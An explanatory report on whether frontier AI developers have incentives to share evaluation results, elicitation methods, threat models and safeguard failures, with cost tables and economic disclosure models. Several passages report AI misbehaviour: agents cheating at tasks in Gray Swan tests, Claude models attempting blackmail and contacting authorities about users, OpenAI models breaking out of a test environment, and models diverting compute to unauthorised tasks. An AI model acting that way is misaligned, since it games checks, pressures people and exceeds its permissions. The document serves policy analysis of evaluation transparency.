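# Whether frontier AI developers have incentives to share evaluation data and methods

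## What there is to share, and with whom

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Before releasing a model, they run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what someone can make it do. Some of these tests measure how useful the model is to customers. The rest, called hazard measurement, assess the harm it could cause. Rivals about to face the same dangers, governments, and businesses considering buying the model could use much of what the developer learns. Whether the developer has a reason to share depends a good deal on which information they want.

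A case from September 2026 helps to distinguish the kinds of information a developer could share. Anthropic had trained a model that it offered in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, a report that includes selected test results. In its *System Card* (2026) for this model, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It added that nobody can be fully confident of this, and that it treats the model as having reached that level of capability as a precaution. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, which test whether a model can plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic had set 0.80 in advance as the level worth noting.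 On a multiple-choice virology test with images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did less well on a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies, meeting all five criteria for one pathogen in ten.

### Data, methods and three kinds of test

Those numbers are evaluation data, which covers everything a test yields: scores, transcripts, failures found, and the human baselines that scores are compared with. Anthropic published the scores and the baseline for the virology tests, but not the transcripts, which are the full records of what the model wrote and did. Outsiders notice when such detail is missing. After Anthropic reported three security incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs, the office of US Representative Casar sent a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered, including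 one that asked for the task prompts and what the models' reasoning traces show.

Evaluation data also includes news that a safeguard has failed, which can be awkward to share. Anthropic runs classifiers, small filtering models that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), drawing on the company's August risk report, recounts that the filters did not run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Anthropic later had another model search the record, and its staff read the 62 flagged conversations that did not come from internal teams or deliberate attack exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic said it published the information partly so that other developers might check for the same gap.

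An evaluation method is how a test is made and run, including the test items, the scoring rules and the software that applies them, the elicitation and the threat model. A developer can release any of these without the others. Anthropic published the scale on which its experts rated the model's help, but not the virology questions. The scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert), and Anthropic reported a median of 2 from the biologists.

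Elicitation means the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic found that refusals lowered its model's scores on several biology tests, so the testers took some of the scores from an earlier version with its safeguards removed. In the expert exercises, they generally gave that version extended thinking time, web search and research tools. A developer can share an outline like this without sharing the exact prompts, settings and training, which are more valuable.

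A threat model describes who might do harm, with what resources and by what steps. Developers already publish summaries of theirs. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, covers the published safety policies of twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in nine. Companies word these thresholds differently. OpenAI asks whether a model helps novices make known biological threats, relative to the tools available in 2021; Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm it adds, at severe scale, when actors with low to medium resources use it. A bare statement of whether a model reached a threshold is therefore hard to compare across companies, and sometimes within one. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's threshold for novel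 weapons had once covered models that "significantly help" such actors. By August, The Next Web reports, the threshold covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and Anthropic judged that its models did not meet it. Someone who received only that judgement, without the threat model, would not have known that the threshold had changed.

A developer's willingness to share a result also depends on the kind of test that produced it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) sorts evaluations into tests of what a system can do, tests for problematic behaviour, and tests of a company's safety protocols. The virology tasks are capability tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a testing company, has examples of the other two kinds. Its behaviour test on cheating measures the share of runs in which an AI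 agent cheats at ordinary tasks, and its safeguard test on biology measures the chance that one attempt at a jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat the safeguards) gets help with biological weapons. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% on the cheating test and 6.2% on the biology test. A developer might be pleased to publish a high capability score, since skill at virology is also useful in medical research, but no developer advertises a high rate of cheating.

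### Recipients, and what each transfer costs

A developer can share evaluation data or methods with the public, a single rival, a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a third-party evaluator, or a closed consortium.

The public usually gets the least information. Anthropic removed some passages from a 2025 pilot risk report because they would increase the risk of misuse, and others because they were commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit to justify publishing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers all the company's models and safeguards together, omits both the text and the title of one appendix. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which another developer commits to publishing evaluations and risk classifications, with the same two exceptions.

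Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its claims, see more. METR read everything that Anthropic had cut from the 2025 report. It received further non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and then said publicly that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. So an evaluator with confidential access can still criticise the developer in public. The terms of access vary. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models, keeps control of its analysis and public write-up, but lets the developer mark confidential business information for removal. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lays out options for publicising this work, from no publicity at all to detailed running reports. One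 option is an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but requires it to disclose that the engagement took place, with its purpose and dates. Less publicity may make developers more willing to take part, but it leaves outsiders with less to judge by. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

The main closed consortium is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit whose six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange some safety information. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon form another. They hope to start their own safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

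The grades in the table are rough judgements of what each transfer would cost the developer, based on who could use the item against it. Most of this is proprietary cost, the profit a firm loses because rivals, attackers or litigants can use what it discloses. Nobody has measured these costs in money.

| Item | The public | A rival | A government institute | A third-party evaluator | A closed consortium |
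|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Medium: rivals and customers read it | Medium: rival gauges progress | Low: closer scrutiny | Low | Medium: members gauge progress |
| Transcripts | High: attackers, litigants, rivals | High: rival studies the model | Medium: scrutiny, leaks | Medium: leaks | High: members study the model |
| Test items | High: attackers; test loses its worth | Medium: saves rival the work | Low: leaks | Low: leaks | Medium: saves members the work |
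| Scoring software | Low: saves rivals some work | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Elicitation recipe | High: attackers and rivals | High: rival gains technique | Medium: leaks | Medium: leaks | High: members gain technique |
| Threat model | Low in summary, high in detail | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Safeguard failure | High before repair, medium after | Medium: rival may exploit the news | Medium: possible penalties | Medium: may become public | Medium: admits a weakness |

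Some of the drawbacks in the first column are not commercial. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding exact prompts: publishing them makes misuse easier, and makes it harder to establish that a model was not trained on them. Its solution is to publish aggregate results and share the detailed evidence only with affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

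### Sharing, reporting and responding

Three different activities are often called information sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates them by timing, direction, purpose and the parties involved. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange of safety knowledge, usually voluntary and in several directions, to learn before anything goes wrong. Incident reporting is a one-way formal notice to a designated authority after a qualifying event, usually required by a law or an agreement. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, done mostly by the affected company's own staff.

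One episode can call for incident response, incident reporting and sharing. In April 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and were using the models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes, which was incident response. A required notice to a regulator would have been incident reporting. Telling other developers how the flaw worked, so they could check their own systems for it, would have been sharing.

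The distinction between sharing and reporting matters here because reporting duties can discourage sharing. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues that if joining a sharing forum exposes companies to reporting duties, they will rationally limit what they share there. The FMF is an industry body and has an interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible enough. This report is mainly about sharing, and it considers reporting duties for their effect on developers' incentives to share.

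### Incentives, and two opposed views

A developer has an incentive to share an item with a particular recipient when what the developer itself gains from the transfer, *G*, is greater than what it loses, *C*. Both terms include delayed or uncertain effects, such as a lawsuit or a customer's trust.

A social benefit is different because most of it goes to others. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a biology test cost one developer $2 million to build and would save each of five rivals $1 million. Sharing the test would save the rivals $5 million in total, but the developer would gain nothing unless the rivals gave something back or someone rewarded it for sharing. It would lose if the rivals spent their savings on competing with it.

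A duty requires a firm to share whether or not sharing benefits it. It changes the firm's incentives only through enforcement, though a law-abiding firm may comply even without enforcement. If a firm that doesn't share faces a penalty *F* with probability *p*, sharing is in its interest when *G* − *C* + *pF* is above zero.

Developers may also share because their stated values call for it. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that developers should publish summaries of their hazard tests, a system card with each major release and regular risk reports. The company may well mean this and act on it even at a loss. It would then be sharing without an incentive, and would continue as long as the people who insist on it stay in charge. A public statement can also create an incentive, if breaking it would embarrass the firm.

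One view is that developers will not share, or will share only what suits them. Evaluation results show rivals how far a model has advanced and customers where it fails, and they can be used as evidence in court. The firm that discloses takes on all of these risks, while the benefit goes largely to competitors who need not reciprocate, so each firm does best by withholding its results whatever the others do. The most useful results may also be the most embarrassing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, whose purpose is to get its members to share, concedes that the value of sharing falls quickly when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

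People who hold the opposite view compare hazard measurement to drug toxicology and call it a common good. Every developer needs to know whether a model can help build a weapon, and none expects to win customers by being the only one that can tell. A catastrophe with one company's model would bring regulation and public anger on all of them, so each has a stake in the others' tests. Where that shared interest is too weak, regulators can require disclosure, buyers can think worse of a firm that stays silent, and courts can make concealment expensive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's governor, similarly argues that once companies disclose their risk assessments and someone verifies them, departures from good practice become apparent and attract scrutiny, which strengthens the incentive to follow it.

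Both arguments treat evaluation results as one thing with one audience, and each may be right about different cells of the table. The first is most persuasive about sharing an elicitation recipe with a direct rival, and the second about sharing a threat-model summary or a safeguard failure that the developer has already fixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a formal model of competition between AI labs, gives another reason to keep the cells separate, because publishing capability findings and publishing safety findings have different effects in the model. If every lab publishes its capability findings at once, all of them work from the same frontier, while research that a lab keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. A virology evaluation score is hard to place in any such scheme because it is both a capability finding and a safety finding.

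## What evaluation results give away to rivals

The case that developers will withhold their evaluation results rests on what competitors and attackers could do with them. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Evaluation results reveal how capable a developer's unreleased models are and where its research is heading.
2. They reveal weaknesses that rivals can use in sales and attackers can use in practice.
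3. Elicitation methods are themselves know-how for making models more capable.
4. The developer that shares bears these costs, while others take most of the benefit.
5. Firms do what is most profitable for them.
6. So developers will withhold their results and methods.

The conclusion follows only if the developer loses more than it gains by sharing, and the argument doesn't establish how much it loses or gains. It also doesn't distinguish between a model that anyone can buy and one that only the company's staff can use, although the developer has much less to hide about a model it sells.

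### What rivals can test for themselves

Once a developer has released a model, a rival can open an account and test it. Anthropic and OpenAI did something close to this in mid-2025, when they agreed to run their own tests for unwanted behaviour on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that each company had to relax some safety filters for the other, and that Anthropic could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning text. A rival with an ordinary account can therefore learn a lot about how the product behaves, but less about the underlying model.

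Independent firms also publish weaknesses that a developer might prefer to keep quiet. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives late-2026 results from Gray Swan's test of cheating, which covers 25 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google DeepMind model, cheated in 62.8% of runs and Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, in 50.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in only 0.8%. Even if Google DeepMind had measured the same thing and withheld the result, its competitors would still have had Gray Swan's figure to use in sales.

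Withholding evaluation results for a released model hides so little from rivals that firms must often have other reasons for doing it. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine Chinese developers. The review found safety results tied to a named model for only 31 of them, nine of which had results by launch. Several of these companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, have published the weights (trained parameters) of leading models, which let anyone run the models on their own machines. These companies cannot be hiding those models' abilities from rivals. They may not have run the tests, or may have expected no customer or regulator to ask for the results. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mostly govern applications and do not require developers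 to assess a model's capabilities.

Secrecy does protect commercially important information about unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and the developer's own internal use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, notes that leading labs do not always release their most capable models, "for safety, commercial, or competitive reasons". IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* relays a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had systems more powerful than those on sale. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, labs have in many cases not deployed safeguards on their internal models. A rival who could read the internal test results would learn which abilities were coming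 and roughly when.

A score shows rivals that a developer has reached a capability, which is useful to know, but not how the developer did it. Sometimes the developer wants rivals to see the result. According to Epoch AI's table of models, OpenAI published o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before releasing it in April 2025. A firm that expects a result to impress investors, customers and recruits may gain more from announcing it than it loses by alerting competitors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers' openness, makes the related point that capability results help companies market their products. Publishing results for unreleased models does give rivals information, but this does the most harm to a firm that is pursuing an approach its rivals have not noticed, or that has fallen behind.

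Results that show a model's weaknesses are harder to use for competitive advantage. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. According to Sherwood News's summary, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting sales explains why Google DeepMind would withhold bad news about its own products, but not why it would withhold bad news about OpenAI's. Perhaps managers expected that if they published such work, OpenAI would publish weaknesses in Google's models.

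A developer can report that a safeguard failed, and how often, while keeping back most of what an attacker would want. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts what a developer might tell outside evaluators about its safeguards into levels. At the minimal level, the developer lists its safety mechanisms and the categories of incident it tracks. A fuller disclosure could add measures of how well its filters classify requests. Comprehensive disclosure includes the filters' thresholds, their weights and the data used in safety training, and a leak at that level could help someone design attacks that get past the safeguards.

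Disclosing a fault is riskier if the developer has not repaired it first. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model with published weights, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, and the model used them to identify the flaws they repaired. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can avoid this risk by installing the repair before disclosing the fault, but one that has published the weights cannot change the copies other people hold.

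### What a delay does to the cost

Information about who is ahead quickly becomes outdated. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and the end of June 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead since GPT-4's, a little over three months.

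An embargo, in which the developer publishes its results a fixed time after releasing the model, should then remove much of the competitive disadvantage of sharing. To estimate how much, suppose a result is sensitive only while the tested model leads, and a leading model has the same chance of losing its lead each week. With a median of seven weeks in the lead, the chance that the model still leads *t* weeks after release is 2^(−*t*/7).

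| Embargo | Chance that the model still leads | Rise in the top score meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 65% | 1.2 points |
| Three months | 27% | 3.7 points |
| Six months | 8% | 7.3 points |

The last column is based on the rise in the record score from 136.6 in September 2024 to 166 in September 2026, or nearly 15 points a year. At that rate, the four-point gap between the first- and third-place models in September 2026 equals about three months of progress.

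The formula overestimates the chance of a long lead. It gives a model an 8% chance of leading for six months, which none has done since GPT-4, and a 27% chance of leading for three months, which almost none except o1 has done. In practice, a three-month embargo would nearly always have outlasted the lead.

The index treats each model separately, though, so a company can break its own record. Epoch AI lists four OpenAI models in a row as record-setters in 2025: o3 in April, o3-pro in June, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5 Pro in October. OpenAI therefore led for nearly six months or more, although no single model did. A competitor reading o3's three-month-old test results that July would have learned about the company still in the lead, and perhaps about methods it was still using.

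An embargo also leaves some costs untouched. Let *L* be what the developer loses by revealing its lead, and *K* what it loses however late it publishes, for instance by giving away a training technique that works on later models too. The cost of sharing after *t* weeks is then

*C*(*t*) = *L* × 2^(−*t*/7) + *K*.

If *L* is $8 million and *K* is $2 million (both invented figures), publishing immediately costs $10 million. The cost falls to $7.2 million after a one-month delay, $4.2 million after three months and $2.6 million after six. A developer that expected sharing to bring $5 million in reputation or goodwill would refuse to publish after one month but agree after three, provided that the delay did not shrink the gain. If *K* were $6 million, the developer would not publish after any delay, because the cost would always exceed the gain.

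Delaying publication reduces the benefit to everyone else, and probably some of the developer's own gain. A warning about what a new model can do is most useful before other models can do the same. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on average, or by six under a stricter test of when one model has caught up with another. With a six-month embargo, the warning would often come after freely available models had reached the same level, while a three-month embargo would leave a few weeks to act on it. The lag is longer for cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. For capability scores, a delay of one to three months looks like a fair compromise. A developer can also share results with a government institute immediately and publish them later.

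These calculations use an index that leaves out the cases where secrecy is most valuable. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, so a model that nobody outside the company can test usually has no score. A company could privately hold a lead of many months while the public ranking changed every few weeks. Developers can also tune their models to the benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are.

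Leads also differ by field. GPT-6 Astra topped the overall index in September 2026, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds Anthropic's advantage in software engineering across most generations of Claude. If customers mainly pay for software work, the results of software tests may stay sensitive for much longer than seven weeks. A different mix of tests can also produce a steadier leader. On the index kept by Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 stayed first from 9 June to mid-July 2026, though its margin shrank from four points to one. Neither index measures profit, so it is an assumption that a developer's secrets lose their value when it loses first place.

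### Elicitation as know-how

Delaying disclosure protects methods least, because a technique may still work after the model it was tested on is retired. But some parts of an evaluation method reveal much more to rivals than others.

A developer loses little commercially by sharing its scoring rules and threat models, because neither makes a model better at anything customers pay for. A threat model that details how someone might make a weapon could help a terrorist, which is a good reason not to publish it, but the developer would lose no business to a competitor who read it.

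An elicitation recipe is more valuable, because teams building coding assistants or research agents use much the same methods to get the best performance from a model. A competitor that obtained the recipe behind a strong result on a biology test could use parts of it in a product for drug companies.

Some people in the self-driving car industry have a similar worry about crash data. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a participant in the research training programme MATS, quotes a study in which Sandhaus and colleagues asked people in the industry why companies don't share this data. Some interviewees feared that the way a company collects, stores and labels its data would reveal key parameters of its machine-learning models. This supports the premise that test data can expose know-how, although companies also use crash data to build their products, which isn't true of most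 evaluation data.

Some elicitation methods need less protection than others. A prompt tuned to one model may do little for another, while a method of extra training is more likely to carry over. Some elicitation only removes a model's tendency to refuse, and few legitimate customers would pay for that. A developer can also publish much of a method while withholding its most valuable part. Bowman and colleagues say that Anthropic was working to release several sets of its test materials for other developers to use, including those for its auditing agent, an AI system that probes other models through long simulated conversations. In the 2025 exercise, the agent ran on a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals. A rival that copied the agent's design would still have to supply such a model itself.

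Anthropic also had something to gain from publishing. Bowman and colleagues explain that no single team can explore all the ways to design a scenario for testing misbehaviour. A developer that publishes its own scenarios may get better ones back. The premise that elicitation is know-how is therefore sound for the elicitation recipe, especially where it involves training, but weak for the surrounding scenarios, scoring rules and threat models.

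### "Safety hoarding"

*On closed-door AI safety research* extends the case for secrecy from test results to safety research in general. It uses "safety hoarding" to mean keeping important safety work private for commercial gain, and suggests several motives. A company might want to be known as the only safe lab, or might expect stricter laws and want to be the first able to comply. Some safety techniques, such as those that stop a model from cheating at its tasks, also make the product better. Others cost so much to run that publishing them would lead people to ask why the company did not use them. A paper that describes a problem without a solution also makes its publisher look bad.

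The author is confident that labs keep some safety research to themselves but much less sure why. Writing a paper takes time, and much useful engineering is not novel enough for one. Some findings would help attackers, or help rivals improve their models' capabilities faster. Others might enter the training data of future models and teach them the behaviour the research describes. The author concedes that reasons like these probably explain most of the unpublished work.

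Much evaluation work goes unpublished. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic write that a significant fraction of work on alignment evaluation happens inside companies like theirs and "either isn't published or is published with significant delays", which they say limits the exchange of ideas and lets blind spots develop. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of that company's safety work was unpublished.

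Staff disagree about the motive. According to the essay, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler met resistance there on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Leo Gao, who also worked at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research on such risks, though he added that his experience might not be typical. A former OpenAI policy researcher found it "much harder to publish things in policy" when a paper raised a problem without solving it. Two senior researchers at Anthropic said they had considerable freedom to publish, limited mainly by the effort it takes. These are only a few recollections, several of them anonymous, and a lack of time could explain them nearly as well as secrecy.

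The changes at Google DeepMind are better evidence of a commercial motive. They included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). This rule selects papers by their value to competitors, whereas a lack of time would delay papers of every kind. One researcher there told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," referring to the 2017 research that today's language models are based on. The seven current and former DeepMind scientists interviewed by the newspaper said the changes aimed to protect the company's edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). However, the embargo covers research papers and does not show that Google DeepMind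 treats hazard test results the same way.

One reader of the essay objected that hoarding work on catastrophic risk doesn't win a company customers. If an AI model helped to cause a pandemic, everyone would suffer, whichever supplier they used, so buyers have little reason to pay extra for a supplier that makes this less likely. The author replied that everyday faults and catastrophic ones are hard to separate. For example, a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks is an alarming sign, and it also increases the customer's bill. Each argument holds for some tests. Customers care whether a model cheats or exceeds its instructions, so a developer with a good method for detecting and fixing such behaviour has a reason to keep it private. They care much less whether their supplier's virology test is better than a competitor's, so a developer has little commercial reason to withhold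 that test.

Another reader warned of the opposite danger, that a company takes the blame for a fault it publishes. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude models sometimes tried blackmail in tests, or contacted the authorities about a user's apparent wrongdoing, and much of the press coverage was hostile. One reply claimed that Anthropic had presented reporting users as a feature, but its system card called this one of the "more concerning extremes". When Anthropic later tested OpenAI's models, it found that all of them occasionally did the same kind of thing. Anthropic had taken the criticism for a fault its competitor's models shared, which gives other developers a reason to let someone else publish first.

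### Whether secrecy pays, and whether firms follow profit

Competitors may well take what a developer shares and give nothing back. But withholding also has drawbacks for the developer, because researchers like to publish and can leave if they are not allowed to. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the data firm Zeki showing that, of the people who left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers say that DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The departures coincided with the new rules, but pay or the prospects of a growing rival could also explain them.

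Those departures also make secrecy less effective. A researcher who changes employer may be bound not to disclose documents, but still knows which approaches worked. The hoarding essay quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". If competitors will learn the substance of a result within months anyway, the developer gives up less by publishing it.

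In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But as late as 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) attributes this to fears that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside one company would carry information to another. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving two labs at once.

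By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have changed its position in some of the talks. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval over full texts but redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may say whether it made major redactions. A developer can still have much influence over a report without a veto, as OpenAI's handling of an earlier one shows. Outside researchers had helped to report on an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, also drawing on Reuters, says that OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data, while the researchers maintained that the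 main findings stood.

Profit clearly affects the terms on which these companies share, but it is not the only factor. A prominent Anthropic employee told the essay's author in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because a redaction made to protect the public looks the same as one made to protect sales. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviews one developer's policy and calls for more detailed criteria, set in advance, for what the company may redact, which would partly address the problem.

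### Items ranked by commercial sensitivity

The list below ranks the items from most to least sensitive, based only on the potential commercial harm to the developer. The order is a judgement from the evidence above.

| Rank | Item | What a competitor gains | What delay does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elicitation recipe, above all one with extra training | Techniques for its own products | Little, if the technique carries over |
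| 2 | Full transcripts from an unreleased model | A close view of how the model works, and material to imitate | Helps somewhat |
| 3 | Scores of an unreleased model | The timing and direction of research | Helps a lot, once the model is out |
| 4 | Safeguard failure not yet repaired | An argument to use with customers | Helps a lot, once the repair is in place |
| 5 | Test items | Saved work, and a chance to train for the test | Little |
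| 6 | Poor behaviour or safeguard scores of a released model | A sales argument, which outside testers may supply anyway | Helps somewhat, as new versions replace the old |
| 7 | Capability scores of a released model | Little that it could not measure itself | Little left to protect |
| 8 | Scoring software | Some saved work | Not needed |
| 9 | Threat model in summary | Almost nothing | Not needed |

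Some items would move if the ranking were by danger to the public. An unrepaired safeguard failure would rank near the top, as would a detailed threat model, which hardly matters commercially. Test items are in the middle of the current ranking because the main reasons for withholding them are not commercial. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* points out that a benchmark compares systems publicly, so a test that some developers have trained on misleads everyone who relies on it.

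Keeping the test items private does not always solve this problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of six developers over 40 monthly rounds, with 13 benchmarks by the end. The developers learned from their scores which abilities each benchmark rewarded and could invest in those abilities. When the evaluator withheld the test items and their weighting, the gap between scores and users' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but widened on a few. The simulation is highly stylised and is meant to suggest hypotheses, not to forecast.

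The two items at the top are also among the most useful to anyone checking a developer's safety claims. A low score on a virology test may mean that the model is harmless, or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring out its ability. The recipe and transcripts are the best evidence for telling which. One person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

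## Reputation, and what buyers infer from silence

Customers react to evaluation results, as rivals do, and when a developer publishes nothing, they may suspect it is hiding something. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, this suspicion alone is enough to make nearly every firm publish what it knows. Those conditions hold much better for some AI evaluations than for others.

### Unravelling, and what stops it

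Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate papers in 1981. It can be illustrated with a market in which models differ only in safety. Safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the score they believe a model has. Each developer knows its own model's score and can publish it or stay silent, but cannot publish a false one.

In a simple example, models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, buyers assume every model is average and pay 50. A developer with a score of 90 loses 40 by staying silent, so it publishes, as does every other developer above 50. Buyers then infer that the silent developers score below 50, and pay the average of that group, which is 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now do better by publishing, so the price of a silent developer's model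 falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Each developer publishes out of self-interest, to avoid being mistaken for a worse one.

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed how a proprietary cost can stop the process partway. Suppose publishing costs a developer *c*, on the same scale as the scores, because of what rivals, attackers or litigants do with the result. Let *t* be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Developers above *t* publish and those below it don't, so buyers pay the silent developers their average score, *t*/2. A developer at *t* earns *t* − *c* by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent, and these are equal when *t* = 2*c*. If *c* is 10, only developers above 20 publish. If *c* is 30, only those above 60 do, and if *c* is 50 or more,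 nobody does.

Ronald Dye added a different complication in 1985, which is that outsiders may not know whether a firm has anything to publish. Suppose that publishing is free again, but only half of all developers have run the test, whatever the quality of their models. Out of 200 developers, 100 have no result, and their models average 50. Of the 100 that ran the test, those below some threshold *t* hide the result. There are *t* of them, and they average *t*/2. Buyers cannot tell the two silent groups apart, so they pay all of them the combined average:

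(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) ÷ (100 + *t*)

For a developer whose model scores exactly at the threshold, the price from publishing, *t*, must equal the price from staying silent. Setting the two equal gives *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, so *t* is about 41. A developer whose model scored 35 can therefore stay silent and sell at 41, because buyers think it may not have run the test. This advantage shrinks as testing becomes more common. If nine developers in ten run the test, the threshold falls to 24.

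Real developers face both obstacles at once. The table gives the score above which a developer that has run the test will publish.

| Cost of publishing | Every developer has tested | Half of developers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 41 |
| 10 | 20 | 52 |
| 30 | 60 | 75 |

### When it pays not to test

Dye's model also implies that a developer has a good reason to run the test as long as it can hide a bad result. It publishes any score above 41, which happens 59% of the time and brings in 71 on average, and otherwise it stays silent and gets 41. Its average payoff is about 59, against 41 for a developer that never tests, so the test is worth running if it costs less than about 17.

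If bad results always come out, through leaks, departing staff or court orders, then silence can only mean that the developer ran no test, and buyers pay 50 for the untested model. A tested model also brings in 50 on average, so if testing costs anything, it loses money on average. A developer that privately suspects its model would score 30 has even less reason to test, because confirming the score would cost it 20 in sales. Buyers might guess that this is why it hasn't tested, and pay less, but they would have to know about the suspicion. Making results harder to hide can therefore lead developers to run fewer tests, unless someone also penalises them for not testing.

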